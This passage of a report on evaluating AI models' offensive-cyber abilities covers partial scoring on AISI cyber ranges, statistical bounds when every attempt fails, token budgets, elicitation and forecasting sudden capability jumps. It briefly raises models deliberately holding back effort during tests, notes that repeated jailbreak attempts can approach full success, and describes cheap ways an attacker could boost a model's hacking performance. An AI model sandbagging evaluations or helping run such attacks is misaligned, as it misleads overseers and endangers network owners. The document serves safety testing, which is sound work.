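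If the steps differ in difficulty, counting them equally can exaggerate progress. Suppose that 30 of the 32 steps took an expert 20 minutes each and the other two took five hours each, for a total of 20 hours, which is AISI's estimate for the whole range. A model that completed 22 short steps before getting stuck on a long one would have completed 69% of the steps, but those steps would account for only 37% of the expert's time.

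AISI later found that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The first version of Mythos Preview was still improving at the token limit. The newer one levelled off at a high average but short of all 32 steps, according to McFadyen and colleagues, so at least some of its remaining failures were probably because it got stuck, not because it needed more tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models they compared on this range, also levelled off, but they thought it had reached the limit of its ability. The meaning of a flat curve therefore depends on whether the model ever finishes.

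### Cooling Tower

A model can fail a test for reasons other than lacking the skill being tested. In Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range, the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office network and never got to try the industrial steps. A score for the whole range would have counted all of those steps as failures.

A tester can avoid this mistake by recording how many attempts reached each stage as well as how many passed it. Ten attempts at an invented range of this kind might look like this:

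| Stage | Attempts that reached it | Attempts that passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Explore the office network | 10 | 10 |
| Cross into the industrial network | 10 | 0 |
| Take control of the equipment | 0 | No result |

The last row is missing data, and reporting it as zero out of ten would be wrong. The tester could fill it in by starting the model inside the industrial network, with the access it would have gained by completing the earlier stages. This turns the last stage into a subtask. AISI did something similar in 2025 with another range, which had nine flags in sequence. It tested the first three flags separately, and models found the easiest one increasingly often but rarely found the other two.

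The newer version of Mythos Preview later completed Cooling Tower, so it had the industrial skills that the range requires. The first version may still have lacked them, because the newer one did better on AISI's cyber tests generally. But anyone who had read the first version's failure as a weakness against industrial systems would have had to reverse that conclusion for the newer one.

### Choosing and reporting a partial score

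Partial credit is most useful when few attempts succeed. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview finished three attempts and Opus 4.6 finished none, which is weak evidence that Mythos Preview was better. If the two models had been equally good, all three successes in their 20 combined attempts would have been Mythos Preview's about 11% of the time. The number of steps completed in each attempt gives much more information, and could show a clear difference even if no attempt had finished.

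Partial scoring can also show the effect of a change in the set-up. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) compares attempts at an office task with and without a "skill", a package of instructions for the AI agent. Every attempt failed under pass-or-fail scoring. On a checklist, the attempt with the skill scored 0.48 higher in one pair and 0.28 lower in another. A tester who ran only one pair could have concluded either that the skill helped or that it hurt, so partial scores need repeated attempts as much as pass-or-fail results do.

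Pass-or-fail results are better evidence than partial scores when the harm depends on finishing and the attacker can try again. Consider one model that completes 31 of 32 steps every time and another that finishes three attempts in ten but otherwise stops after five steps. The first completes 97% of the steps on average and the second 41%. But an attacker with ten independent attempts would take over the network 97% of the time with the second model and never with the first. The first would be more dangerous only if the attacker could do the missing step.

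To let readers judge both kinds of danger, a tester should publish the number of steps completed in every attempt, or at least the number of attempts that finished and the average number of steps completed in the rest. The report should also show where the unfinished attempts stopped and why. Ten attempts that stop at the same step suggest a single obstacle, which a hint, a new tool or a slightly better model might remove. If they stop at ten different steps, the model is more likely to be generally unreliable, and removing one obstacle would help it less.

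The report needs to explain how steps or subtasks count towards the total, because this can change the score a great deal. Suppose a model solves both subtasks of a short task and two of the ten subtasks of a long one. Its score is 60% if the tester averages the scores for the two tasks, as Zhang and colleagues did, but 33% if the tester pools all twelve subtasks, as in the results from Mayoral-Vilches. Weighting each step by the time it takes an expert is probably the fairest choice for a range whose steps differ greatly in length, provided that someone has timed them. The tester should choose the weights before seeing any results, since a developer who chose them afterwards could pick whichever made the model look safest.

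## Interpret zero successes: attempts, compute and elicitation

A model that fails a task on every attempt scores 0%, but its real chance of success may be well above zero. The gap depends on how many attempts the testers made, how many tokens they allowed for each, and how well they set the model up.

### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose a model has the same chance p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It will fail n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually reject any value of p that would make the failures less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest chance that the failures leave open:

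upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is 26% for 10 failures, 22% for 12, and 3% for 100. Dividing 3 by the number of failures gives almost the same bound once there are more than about 20.

A small chance of success per attempt matters if an attacker can retry. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in B attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^B. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt would fail all ten runs of a test 82% of the time, but an attacker who used it for 50 attempts would succeed at least once 64% of the time.

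| Failures in a row | Highest chance per attempt | Highest chance of a success in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | over 99% |
| 10 | 26% | over 99% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

If every test attempt fails, an attacker who makes the same number of attempts could still have up to a 95% chance of success, whatever that number is. To lower that limit to 5%, testers need about 58 failed attempts for each attempt the attacker makes. Ten or 12 failed runs per task can therefore support a claim that a model is unreliable at an attack, but not that it can't do it.

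### Repeats of one task and samples of tasks

A hundred failures on one task put an upper bound of 3% on the model's chance of solving that task. One failure on each of a hundred tasks puts the same bound on the model's average success rate across the pool those tasks came from, provided the testers drew them at random.

An average success rate of 2% could mean that the model has a 2% chance on every task, or that it always solves one task in 50 and never solves the rest. Someone who attacks a single target 50 times would succeed about 64% of the time in the first case and 2% of the time in the second. Someone who attacks 50 different targets once each would succeed about 64% of the time in both cases. The average is therefore a reasonable guide to the danger from criminals who don't care whom they hit, but a poor one to the danger from a state that wants to break into one particular network.

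*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates the two kinds of uncertainty by estimating each task's success rate from repeated runs, then averaging over the tasks.

Pooling runs across tasks can produce an upper bound on the success rate that is much too low. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its runs, or 664 failures in total. If these had been 664 attempts at a single task, the upper bound would have been 0.45%. But when two modified versions of the agent made another 664 attempts at the same 83 tasks, they succeeded ten times, or 1.5% of the time. The successes came from only seven of the tasks.

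The paper doesn't attribute these successes to the modifications, because an agent with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt would fail eight times in a row 43% of the time. The pooled bound was too low partly because it covered only the 83 tasks the agent had failed, and some of those failures were probably bad luck. A tester who defines the hardest level of a test as whatever the model didn't solve makes the same mistake.

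GPT-6 Astra's zero out of seven on Irregular's Elite challenges is also weak evidence, but because there were so few tasks. Even if the seven were a random sample from a larger set of similar challenges, Astra might be able to solve up to 35% of that larger set.

Readers can't calculate a bound unless the report gives the number of runs, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that studies too rarely report it.

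### Estimating a small chance from milestones

A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts usually has to be run many times before it succeeds. In 2024 Google DeepMind proposed two ways to estimate such low success rates with fewer runs. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested both.

The first method divides the task into milestones. Testers estimate the model's chance of reaching each milestone when it starts with the earlier ones completed, then multiply the estimates. If a task has two milestones and the model has a 5% chance at each, its chance of completing the task is 1 in 400. A hundred attempts at the full task would have a 78% chance of producing no successes, whereas a hundred attempts at each milestone would produce about five successes per milestone.

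Højmark and colleagues compared these estimates with the results of 100 full runs on each of ten tasks. When they required a full run to pass every milestone in order, the estimates were consistent with the actual success rates on nine of the ten tasks. When they counted any run with the right final answer, the estimates were consistently too low, and the actual rate fell outside the margin of error on seven tasks. The models reached the answer by routes that the milestones didn't cover. An attacker needs only the final result, so the second comparison is the relevant one for safety.

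The milestone method can also give an upper bound on the chance of success when a model fails every milestone. DeepMind ran two early Gemini models on a task with four milestones, and both failed all ten attempts at each one. DeepMind calculated from these results that the chance of completing the task in a single trial was below 1 in 2,700.

The risk over many attempts depends on how much progress the model loses when it fails, as Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) show in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*. They reanalysed the same 40 failures, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt and using a 97.5% confidence level. The model could make 185 attempts before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1% if every failure sends it back to the start, but only ten if it keeps its progress.

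At that confidence level, the failures are compatible with a chance of 8.8% at every milestone. With that chance and 50 attempts, a model would complete all four milestones 65% of the time if it kept its progress between attempts, but less than 0.3% of the time if it had to start over each time. A hacker who steals a password can often keep using it after a later step fails, so many real intrusions are probably closer to the case where progress is kept.

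Both calculations assume that the chance of passing each milestone never rises above the tested chance, whatever happened earlier in the attempt. That is false if the model tends to pass or fail the milestones together. Multiplying four 10% chances gives 1 in 10,000, but the true chance could then be as high as 1 in 10.

### Counting an expert's help

DeepMind's second method, expert best-of-N, is for models that can't get past a milestone. It estimates the model's chance of success from how much help it needs:

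1. Whenever the model has to act, the testers sample N possible next steps from it.
2. They sort these by how probable the model considered each one.
3. An expert reads down the list and picks the first step that seems likely to make progress.
4. If the expert picks number i on the list, the testers record log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help. The first option costs 1 bit, the second about 2.6 and the third about 3.6.
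5. They add up the bits and convert the total into a probability, which is ½ multiplied by itself once per bit.

This is the same as multiplying together the values of 1 ÷ (i(i + 1)) for every step. If the expert picks the first option, then the first again, then the third, the estimate is ½ × ½ × 1/12, or about 2%.

The method can underestimate the model's chance of success because every step, however easy, at least halves the estimate. Suppose a task has 20 simple steps and nearly everything the model suggests would work. The expert would pick the first option every time, and the method would put the chance of success at about one in a million, although the model would almost always succeed without help. A correct formula would use the ratio of the model's probability of choosing each step alone to the expert's probability of selecting it, which is close to 1 for an easy step.

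In Højmark and colleagues' tests, the method underestimated the success rate on every task, and its estimates correlated only weakly with the actual rates. Underestimates are dangerous because they make a capable model look safe. The expert's choices can still show that a model can produce the right next step but rarely picks it, which is useful to know if an attacker with some training might guide the model. But those choices shouldn't be turned into a probability with this formula.

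### Very large samples and extrapolation

The simplest alternative is to run the task many more times. This has no built-in bias, and it can change the conclusion. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards often fail on a single try but can approach 100% success when repeated.

Running this many attempts is expensive. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with Irregular, put the average cost of a run with a 50-million-token limit at about $10. At that price, the 3,000 failures in the last row of the table would cost about $30,000 per task. An evaluator could afford that for a few critical tasks but not for a whole suite, and longer attacks would cost more.

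Extrapolation is meant to give the same information from fewer samples. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested at most a thousand prompts to predict whether any of tens of thousands of prompts would make a model give dangerous chemical or biological instructions. They first estimated the chance of a harmful answer to each tested prompt. In most experiments, they calculated this from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of a particular harmful answer, which takes much less compute than sampling thousands of answers.

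They then took the ten prompts with the highest chances and fitted a straight line to them, plotting each chance p as −log(−log p) against the logarithm of the number of prompts. Extending the line predicts the highest chance among many more prompts. In an invented example, the highest chance is 0.01% among 100 prompts and 1% among 1,000. The tenfold increase in prompts has halved the logarithm of the chance, which is the same as taking the chance's square root. If the line continues, the highest chance will be 10% among 10,000 prompts and 32% among 100,000.

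The forecasts of the highest chance were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They underestimated it 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more than that.

This is unlikely to work as well for hacking. A long attack has no single correct text whose probability a tester can read from the model, and a task with no successes provides no starting point for the line. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) describes newer methods for rare outputs, including importance sampling and techniques from statistical physics. These methods also estimate the risk of individual prompts, but the paper's own approach could carry over more easily because it uses the results of a few low-compute runs to choose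 which prompts to test further.

Very small estimates also need a check described by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) in *Probing the Improbable*. A calculated probability is suspect if the calculation is much more likely to be wrong than the event is to happen. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the assumptions behind DeepMind's figure of 1 in 2,700 are false, and that the model's true chance of success would then be 10%. The overall chance of success is about 1 in 190, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the assumptions are false.

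### Runs that reach the token limit

All these bounds apply only at the token budget the testers used. In AISI's 2026 compute study, models solved about 8% of the narrow cyber tasks only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more, and some of those tasks took up to 50 million. The best models' 80% time horizon was about 14 hours at 50 million tokens but only about 2 hours at 2.5 million. No tested model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

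That minimum changes how many of the earlier failures on The Last Ones count. AISI ran Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 15 times each, but continued only five of each model's runs past 10 million tokens. Fifteen failures would put the upper bound on a model's success rate at 18%. But if an attack needs at least 30 million tokens, the ten shorter runs had no chance of succeeding, and the five longer ones give a bound of 45%.

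Statisticians call a result censored when observation stops before the outcome is known, as when a medical study ends while some patients are still alive. A run that reaches its token limit is censored. Suppose two of ten runs succeed, three end because the model gives up, and five reach the limit. The success rate at that budget is 20%. With more tokens, it could have been anywhere from 20% to 70%, depending on how those five ended. A tester should report the three groups separately.

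Longer tasks need more tokens, so testers can check before they start whether their budget is large enough. AISI's rough guide is thousands of tokens for a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week, though the relationship varies a lot between tasks. Ten million tokens would be plenty for a one-hour task but far too few for a one-week task, so ten failures on the one-week task would be almost no evidence that the model lacks the skill.

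In an earlier study of seven models on its two cyber ranges, AISI found that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved progress by up to 59%. This required no technical sophistication from the operator, so an attacker without special skill could do the same.

### Testing for a plateau

If the success rate has stopped rising well before the limit, more tokens would probably have made little difference. McFadyen and colleagues check this by comparing the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

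growth = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀(2)

Growth here means the number of percentage points a model would gain from ten times as many tokens if it kept improving at the same rate. Growth below 1 point counts as a plateau. A model that solves 40% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 41.5% with 50 million has a growth of 5 points, so it is still improving.

All ten models in their analysis were still improving on AISI's CTF tasks at 50 million tokens. However, a single lucky run can move a model from "plateau" to "still improving". The CTF suite had 71 tasks with five attempts each, so one success in the second half of the budget would produce growth of 0.9 points, just below the threshold for "still improving", and two would produce 1.9.

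The test also fails when there are no successes, because a score that stays at zero looks like a plateau. At 20 million tokens, every model would have shown a flat line for complete takeovers of The Last Ones, including those that later succeeded with more tokens. For a task that no model has finished, testers should apply the plateau test to the number of steps completed.

AISI and Irregular suggest choosing a token budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. This cost is high at small budgets because short runs rarely succeed. It falls as more runs succeed, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that will fail anyway. An attacker who wants value for money would choose the budget where the cost per success is lowest. But that budget can't be calculated without at least one success, and it doesn't mark the limit of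 the model's ability. A state attacking a valuable target might pay ten times the most efficient price, so a safety claim about states needs a larger budget.

McFadyen and colleagues count a model as able to do a task only if it succeeds in at least two of five attempts, to exclude lucky results. This rule is sensible for measuring progress but too strict for ruling out danger. A model with a 20% chance of success per attempt would fail it 74% of the time, but would succeed at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time.

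### Long runs, fresh starts and wasted tokens

A tester with 100 million tokens can use them for one long run or ten shorter ones. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) treats the number of attempts and the number of turns in each as separate budgets, because repeating a short attempt can't give a model the information it would get from interacting with its environment for longer. On The Last Ones, one run of 100 million tokens might succeed where ten runs of 10 million would all fail.

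Beyond some length, though, a new attempt is a better use of tokens than a longer run. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The systems kept improving as the budget grew, but long runs eventually lost their advantage over new, independent attempts, at a point that differed between systems and tasks. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that long runs reached a plateau. It also found that multiple attempts helped less than they should have, because models often produced a right answer but couldn't identify it. This second problem is largely absent in hacking, because a correct flag or a working break-in is easy to recognise.

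On some benchmarks, extra tokens barely help. McFadyen and colleagues raised the token budget for HealthBench, a set of medical conversations marked against doctors' criteria, from 16,000 to 10 million, and the average score rose by only 0.3 points. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, also rose by 0.3 points when the budget went from 16 million to 30 million. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and least when feedback is weak.

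Even in hacking, weaker models can waste a large budget. In the *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), government institutes tested two unnamed open models on Cybench and on InterCode, an easier set of hacking tasks. Model E's runs were often censored, with about 81% of its failed Cybench runs reaching the limit of 2.5 million tokens. But doubling the limit hardly changed its success rate, and neither model improved much beyond 1 million tokens. Model F usually gave up early by calling a tool that ended the run. A high share of censored runs is therefore a reason to test a larger budget, but it doesn't prove that the model would have succeeded with one.

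Five attempts per task may be enough to estimate a model's average over many tasks, but they are too few to show that it can't solve a particular one. In the exercise, the uncertainty in the average levelled off after about five attempts per task, but Model F had both successes and failures on 57% of the InterCode tasks, and Model E on 49%.

### Drawing out the model's full ability

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through better prompts, tools, settings or extra training. When elicitation is poor, a model can fail many times for reasons that have little to do with skill, and repeating the test only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

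An attacker can improve a model cheaply. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) limited a hypothetical attacker to eight hours of computing on one high-end graphics processor, at a cost of less than $36, with no outside help. They tried five ways to improve Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model: making more attempts, allowing more turns, having the model rewrite its prompt after each failure, training it on 33 of its own successful runs, and having it redesign its scaffold.

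Rewriting the prompt worked best, scoring more than 40% above the baseline on 36 InterCode tasks and beating repeated sampling. But the 58% baseline was the success rate for one attempt, whereas the scores for prompt rewriting and repeated sampling counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Part of the gain therefore comes from retrying. InterCode's tasks also come from a competition for high school students, so the experiment doesn't show how much spending $36 would help on the hardest tasks.

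Wei and colleagues point out that how often an attacker can retry depends on the target. An attacker who has a copy of a program can reset it and start again as often as necessary. A login page may lock the account after a few wrong guesses, so the attacker has to improve the model beforehand and may get only one attempt. After ten rounds of extra training, the model did better on a single attempt at the practice tasks but worse over many attempts, because its attempts had become too similar. Testers who want to cover both kinds of attacker need to report the single-attempt and many-attempt scores. Wei and colleagues also advise raising the number of attempts and turns until the results stop improving, and publishing evidence that they have stopped.

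The joint exercise found much smaller effects. Telling the models to reason step by step made no significant difference, and neither did removing the command line or the Python tool. Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, didn't affect Model F, but high values hurt Model E's performance.

The two studies are compatible. The institutes changed one general setting at a time, and a model without the command line could still do much the same work in Python. Wei and colleagues let the model learn from its own failures on each task, which is closer to what a determined attacker would do. They also removed the tool for giving up, a kind of tool that Model F used to end many of its runs. A tester who finds that a few standard prompts make no difference hasn't shown that the model has reached its limit.

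The best way to find out why a model failed is to read the records of its runs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that tool-use errors account for more than half of the failed tasks in many agent evaluations. Some of these errors are real weaknesses, but others come from a scaffold that doesn't suit the model or from contradictory instructions. If five of ten failures came from a broken tool, only five are valid, and the upper bound rises from 26% to 45%. The tester should repair the tool and repeat those runs.

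METR (2024) recommended using the best-performing version of a model and its scaffold, and checking that a new model is not noticeably worse than older ones at basics such as following instructions and using tools. If it is worse, its failures are more likely to come from the set-up than from a lack of ability. A model may also hold back effort on purpose, in which case more attempts and tokens might not reveal what it can do.

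## Predict the hardest tasks from the easier ones

Failure on the hardest tasks describes only the models already tested. A government preparing for AI-run attacks also needs to know how long later models will keep failing. Scores on easier tasks might help predict this if they follow a regular upward trend, but if abilities appear suddenly, a score of zero on the hardest tasks gives no warning.

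### The dispute over sudden abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues argued that some abilities appear suddenly. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on sums with three-digit numbers, but the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

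Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump often comes from how answers are scored. A sum usually counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model has an independent chance p of getting each of five digits right, its chance of getting the whole answer right is p⁵.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right |
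|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 98% | 90% |

When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial marks for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with size. When they used more test questions, even the small models scored above zero. They also found that over 92% of the apparently emergent abilities in BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests, occurred under just two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match with the right answer and the other giving an all-or-nothing multiple-choice mark.

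Jason Wei answered that people usually want exact answers from arithmetic, so a jump in exact answers matters even if another measure rises smoothly. This applies strongly to hacking. The chance of completing an attack with many steps follows the same formula as the chance of getting a sum with many digits right, and most of the harm comes from completing the attack. The risk can therefore jump while the underlying skill rises steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues' finding is still useful to testers, because tracking the smoother quantity could show the jump coming, provided they know which quantity to track and measure it before the jump.

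### Forecasting agents' scores

Before it finished training GPT-4, OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute to predict GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023). The predictions were fairly accurate for most groups of problems. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, because small models solve such problems too rarely for anyone to estimate a pass rate, so the forecast didn't cover the tasks that matter most here.

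*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) combined public models' scores on standard benchmarks into a few underlying abilities. As those abilities rose, scores on supposedly emergent tasks followed a smooth S-shaped curve. The simpler benchmarks also predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, which is a model that acts through tools.

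In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues predicted the benchmark scores of future models. They used release dates to predict a general ability rating, and that rating to predict the scores. They forecast that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. The best models solved about 81% at that time, so the forecast was slightly too high but useful.

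These forecasts concern average scores on benchmarks that models could already partly solve. For tasks on which models score zero, Snell, Wallace and colleagues proposed a different approach in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). They gave weaker models extra training on the task itself, which made the ability appear earlier, and used the results to predict when it would appear without that training. This worked for models with up to four times as much compute, which is a fairly short forecasting range. The tasks came from standard language benchmarks and were much shorter than a network attack.

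### How long a zero should last on a steady trend

If the trend continues, we can calculate a forecast for the hardest tasks from a model's time horizon. In the invented four-rung ladder, each of the ten top tasks would take a person about 55 hours. The model's 50% horizon is one hour and the slope of its curve is 1. The horizon has to double about 5.8 times before the model can solve half of the top tasks, because 2^5.8 is about 55.

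The first success should come much sooner. After two doublings, a model would have a four-hour horizon and a 6.7% chance of solving each top task, which gives it an even chance of solving at least one of the ten.

| Doubling time | Even chance of a first success | Half the top tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 16 months | 46 months |
| 4.7 months | 9 months | 27 months |
| 3.6 months | 7 months | 21 months |

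If progress is steady, models should solve a top task occasionally for a long period before they do so reliably. If models go from no successes to solving nearly everything in a few months, either progress has sped up or success depends more sharply on ability than the slope of 1 assumes. With a slope of 2 and a doubling time of 4.7 months, the first success would come after about 18 months instead of nine, and the model would solve half the tasks only nine months after that.

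If the top tasks are only as hard for models as 27-hour tasks, every date in the table moves earlier by about one doubling time.

### The measured doubling times

AISI estimated in November 2025 that the horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when developers began releasing models trained to reason at length before answering. The table shows both estimates, and two for software, as yearly growth.

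| Tasks | Source of the estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Hacking | AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Software | AISI's calculation from METR's results | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
| Mostly software | METR, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour, though on a different set of tasks.

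Leaving out models one at a time can show whether a past trend depends on a single result, but not whether the trend will continue. AISI's February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model was left out. Yet the next two leading models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than both the 8-month and 4.7-month trends had implied.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes under AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens. By a rough calculation, doubling every 4.7 months would have raised the leading horizon to about 40 minutes by April 2026. In AISI's later study of compute, the best models reached about two hours under the same limit, roughly three times the predicted length.

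AISI couldn't tell whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one. Both solved nearly all of the suite's longest tasks, so their upper error bars were very wide.

The break may also not have extended to software tasks. On METR's software tasks, including Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time only from 4.2 to 4 months, although the model far exceeded AISI's hacking trend. The comparison is imperfect because the two organisations tested somewhat different sets of models, but it suggests that a steady trend in software doesn't guarantee a steady one in hacking.

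Nor does a ceiling always last until the next release, as the newer version of Mythos Preview showed on Cooling Tower.

### Irregular's hard tasks

Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* shows the clearest jump on a fixed set of tasks. Irregular keeps a private set of self-contained hacking challenges, sorted into easy, medium and hard by its SOLVE scores. Over 18 months, the success rate on the easy and medium challenges rose steadily. The rate on the hard ones stayed near zero until mid-2025, then reached about 60% by late fall.

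A steady trend would not have predicted this. If "near zero" meant 2% and the slope were 1, five months at AISI's 4.7-month doubling time would have multiplied the odds of success by about 2.1, raising the success rate to only about 4%. Even with a slope of 3, the rate would have risen to just 16%.

The hard challenges may have had an unusually steep curve. They involve combining several flaws, working out undocumented network protocols and breaking unfamiliar encryption, so a small improvement at each stage could greatly raise the chance of finishing. Better models are only part of the explanation, because the scaffolds also changed between points on Irregular's curves. Each point averages results from the most capable models available at the time. Irregular credits better reasoning, training data, scaffolds and tools.

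A tester who reran an old scaffold on each new model might therefore have seen a smaller jump. Keeping the set-up fixed makes the trend easier to interpret. But attackers can upgrade their tools, so a forecast of the danger has to allow for better scaffolds as well as better models.

Public results turned upward at about the same time. The best Cybench scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, with most models still below 25% in late 2024. Some developers tested only part of Cybench, and its tasks are public, so models may have trained on the solutions. Irregular's challenges are private and so less exposed to that problem, which makes memorised answers less likely to explain the whole rise.

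Despite the jump, Irregular called long attack chains "an effective barrier", but warned against treating such limits as stable. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The work took five months.

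In earlier ranges, AISI planted a weak route for models to find, but it did not plant one in Zero Energy. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy is meant to test whether a model can discover and exploit a way in by itself. The designers had considered how an attacker might approach the network and had put it through a security review.

| Model | Result | Median time per solve | Median cost per solve |
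|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two models' success rates are too close to the maximum to show which is better at the task, but GPT-6.2 Astra needed less than half the time and money.

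AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models "blew through" AISI's new tests the first time it ran them. He added, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI may have been surprised partly because both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its ranges before. A model can finish a range with a planted route by applying known techniques, so testers have little chance to see there whether the model can do original research.

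AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary user could do with them. Automated security controls were running, but no security team watched the network or responded, so the result also doesn't show whether the models could avoid being caught. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the range is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. This gives an attacker fewer ways in, but also less to search through.

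A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but AISI describes the starting point as "assumed compromise", as if an attacker had already gained some access to the network. The next version will test attacks from outside the network separately from attacks that begin inside it. Until then, the result is much better evidence that the models can take over a hardened network from inside than that they can break into one.

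The mistake makes GPT-5.6 Sol's failure slightly more informative, because Sol failed despite the extra help. But AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

### Whether the easier tests gave warning

Sol and GPT-6 Astra came out about two months apart, but Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. AISI published both results together, however, so Sol's failure was never presented on its own as a reason for reassurance.

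Thesis9 reports Sol's result but not how many attempts it made or how far they got. If Sol failed twelve times, the number of runs that AISI started with each Astra model, its chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 22%. If it failed five times, that chance could be as high as 45%. Progress is harder to score than on The Last Ones, because a range without a planted route has no set list of steps. Testers could instead record the access that a model gains, such as a working password, control of one machine or control of the whole network. If Sol had often gained control of several machines, a later success would have been much less surprising than if it had never got beyond its starting point.

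Other tests of Sol did give some warning. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices. Sol's success rate on FrontierCyber was low but well above zero. GPT-5.5 had found the most severe of these flaws, so the previous generation already had this ability.

Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra show which kinds of task could have revealed the improvement.

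| Irregular's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single-skill tasks: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Single-skill tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single-skill tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| FrontierCyber: all challenges | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

The difference between the two models was clearest on challenges of medium difficulty. It was small on Irregular's simulated network attacks because Sol had little room to improve, and it did not show on FrontierCyber's Elite challenges because neither model solved any.

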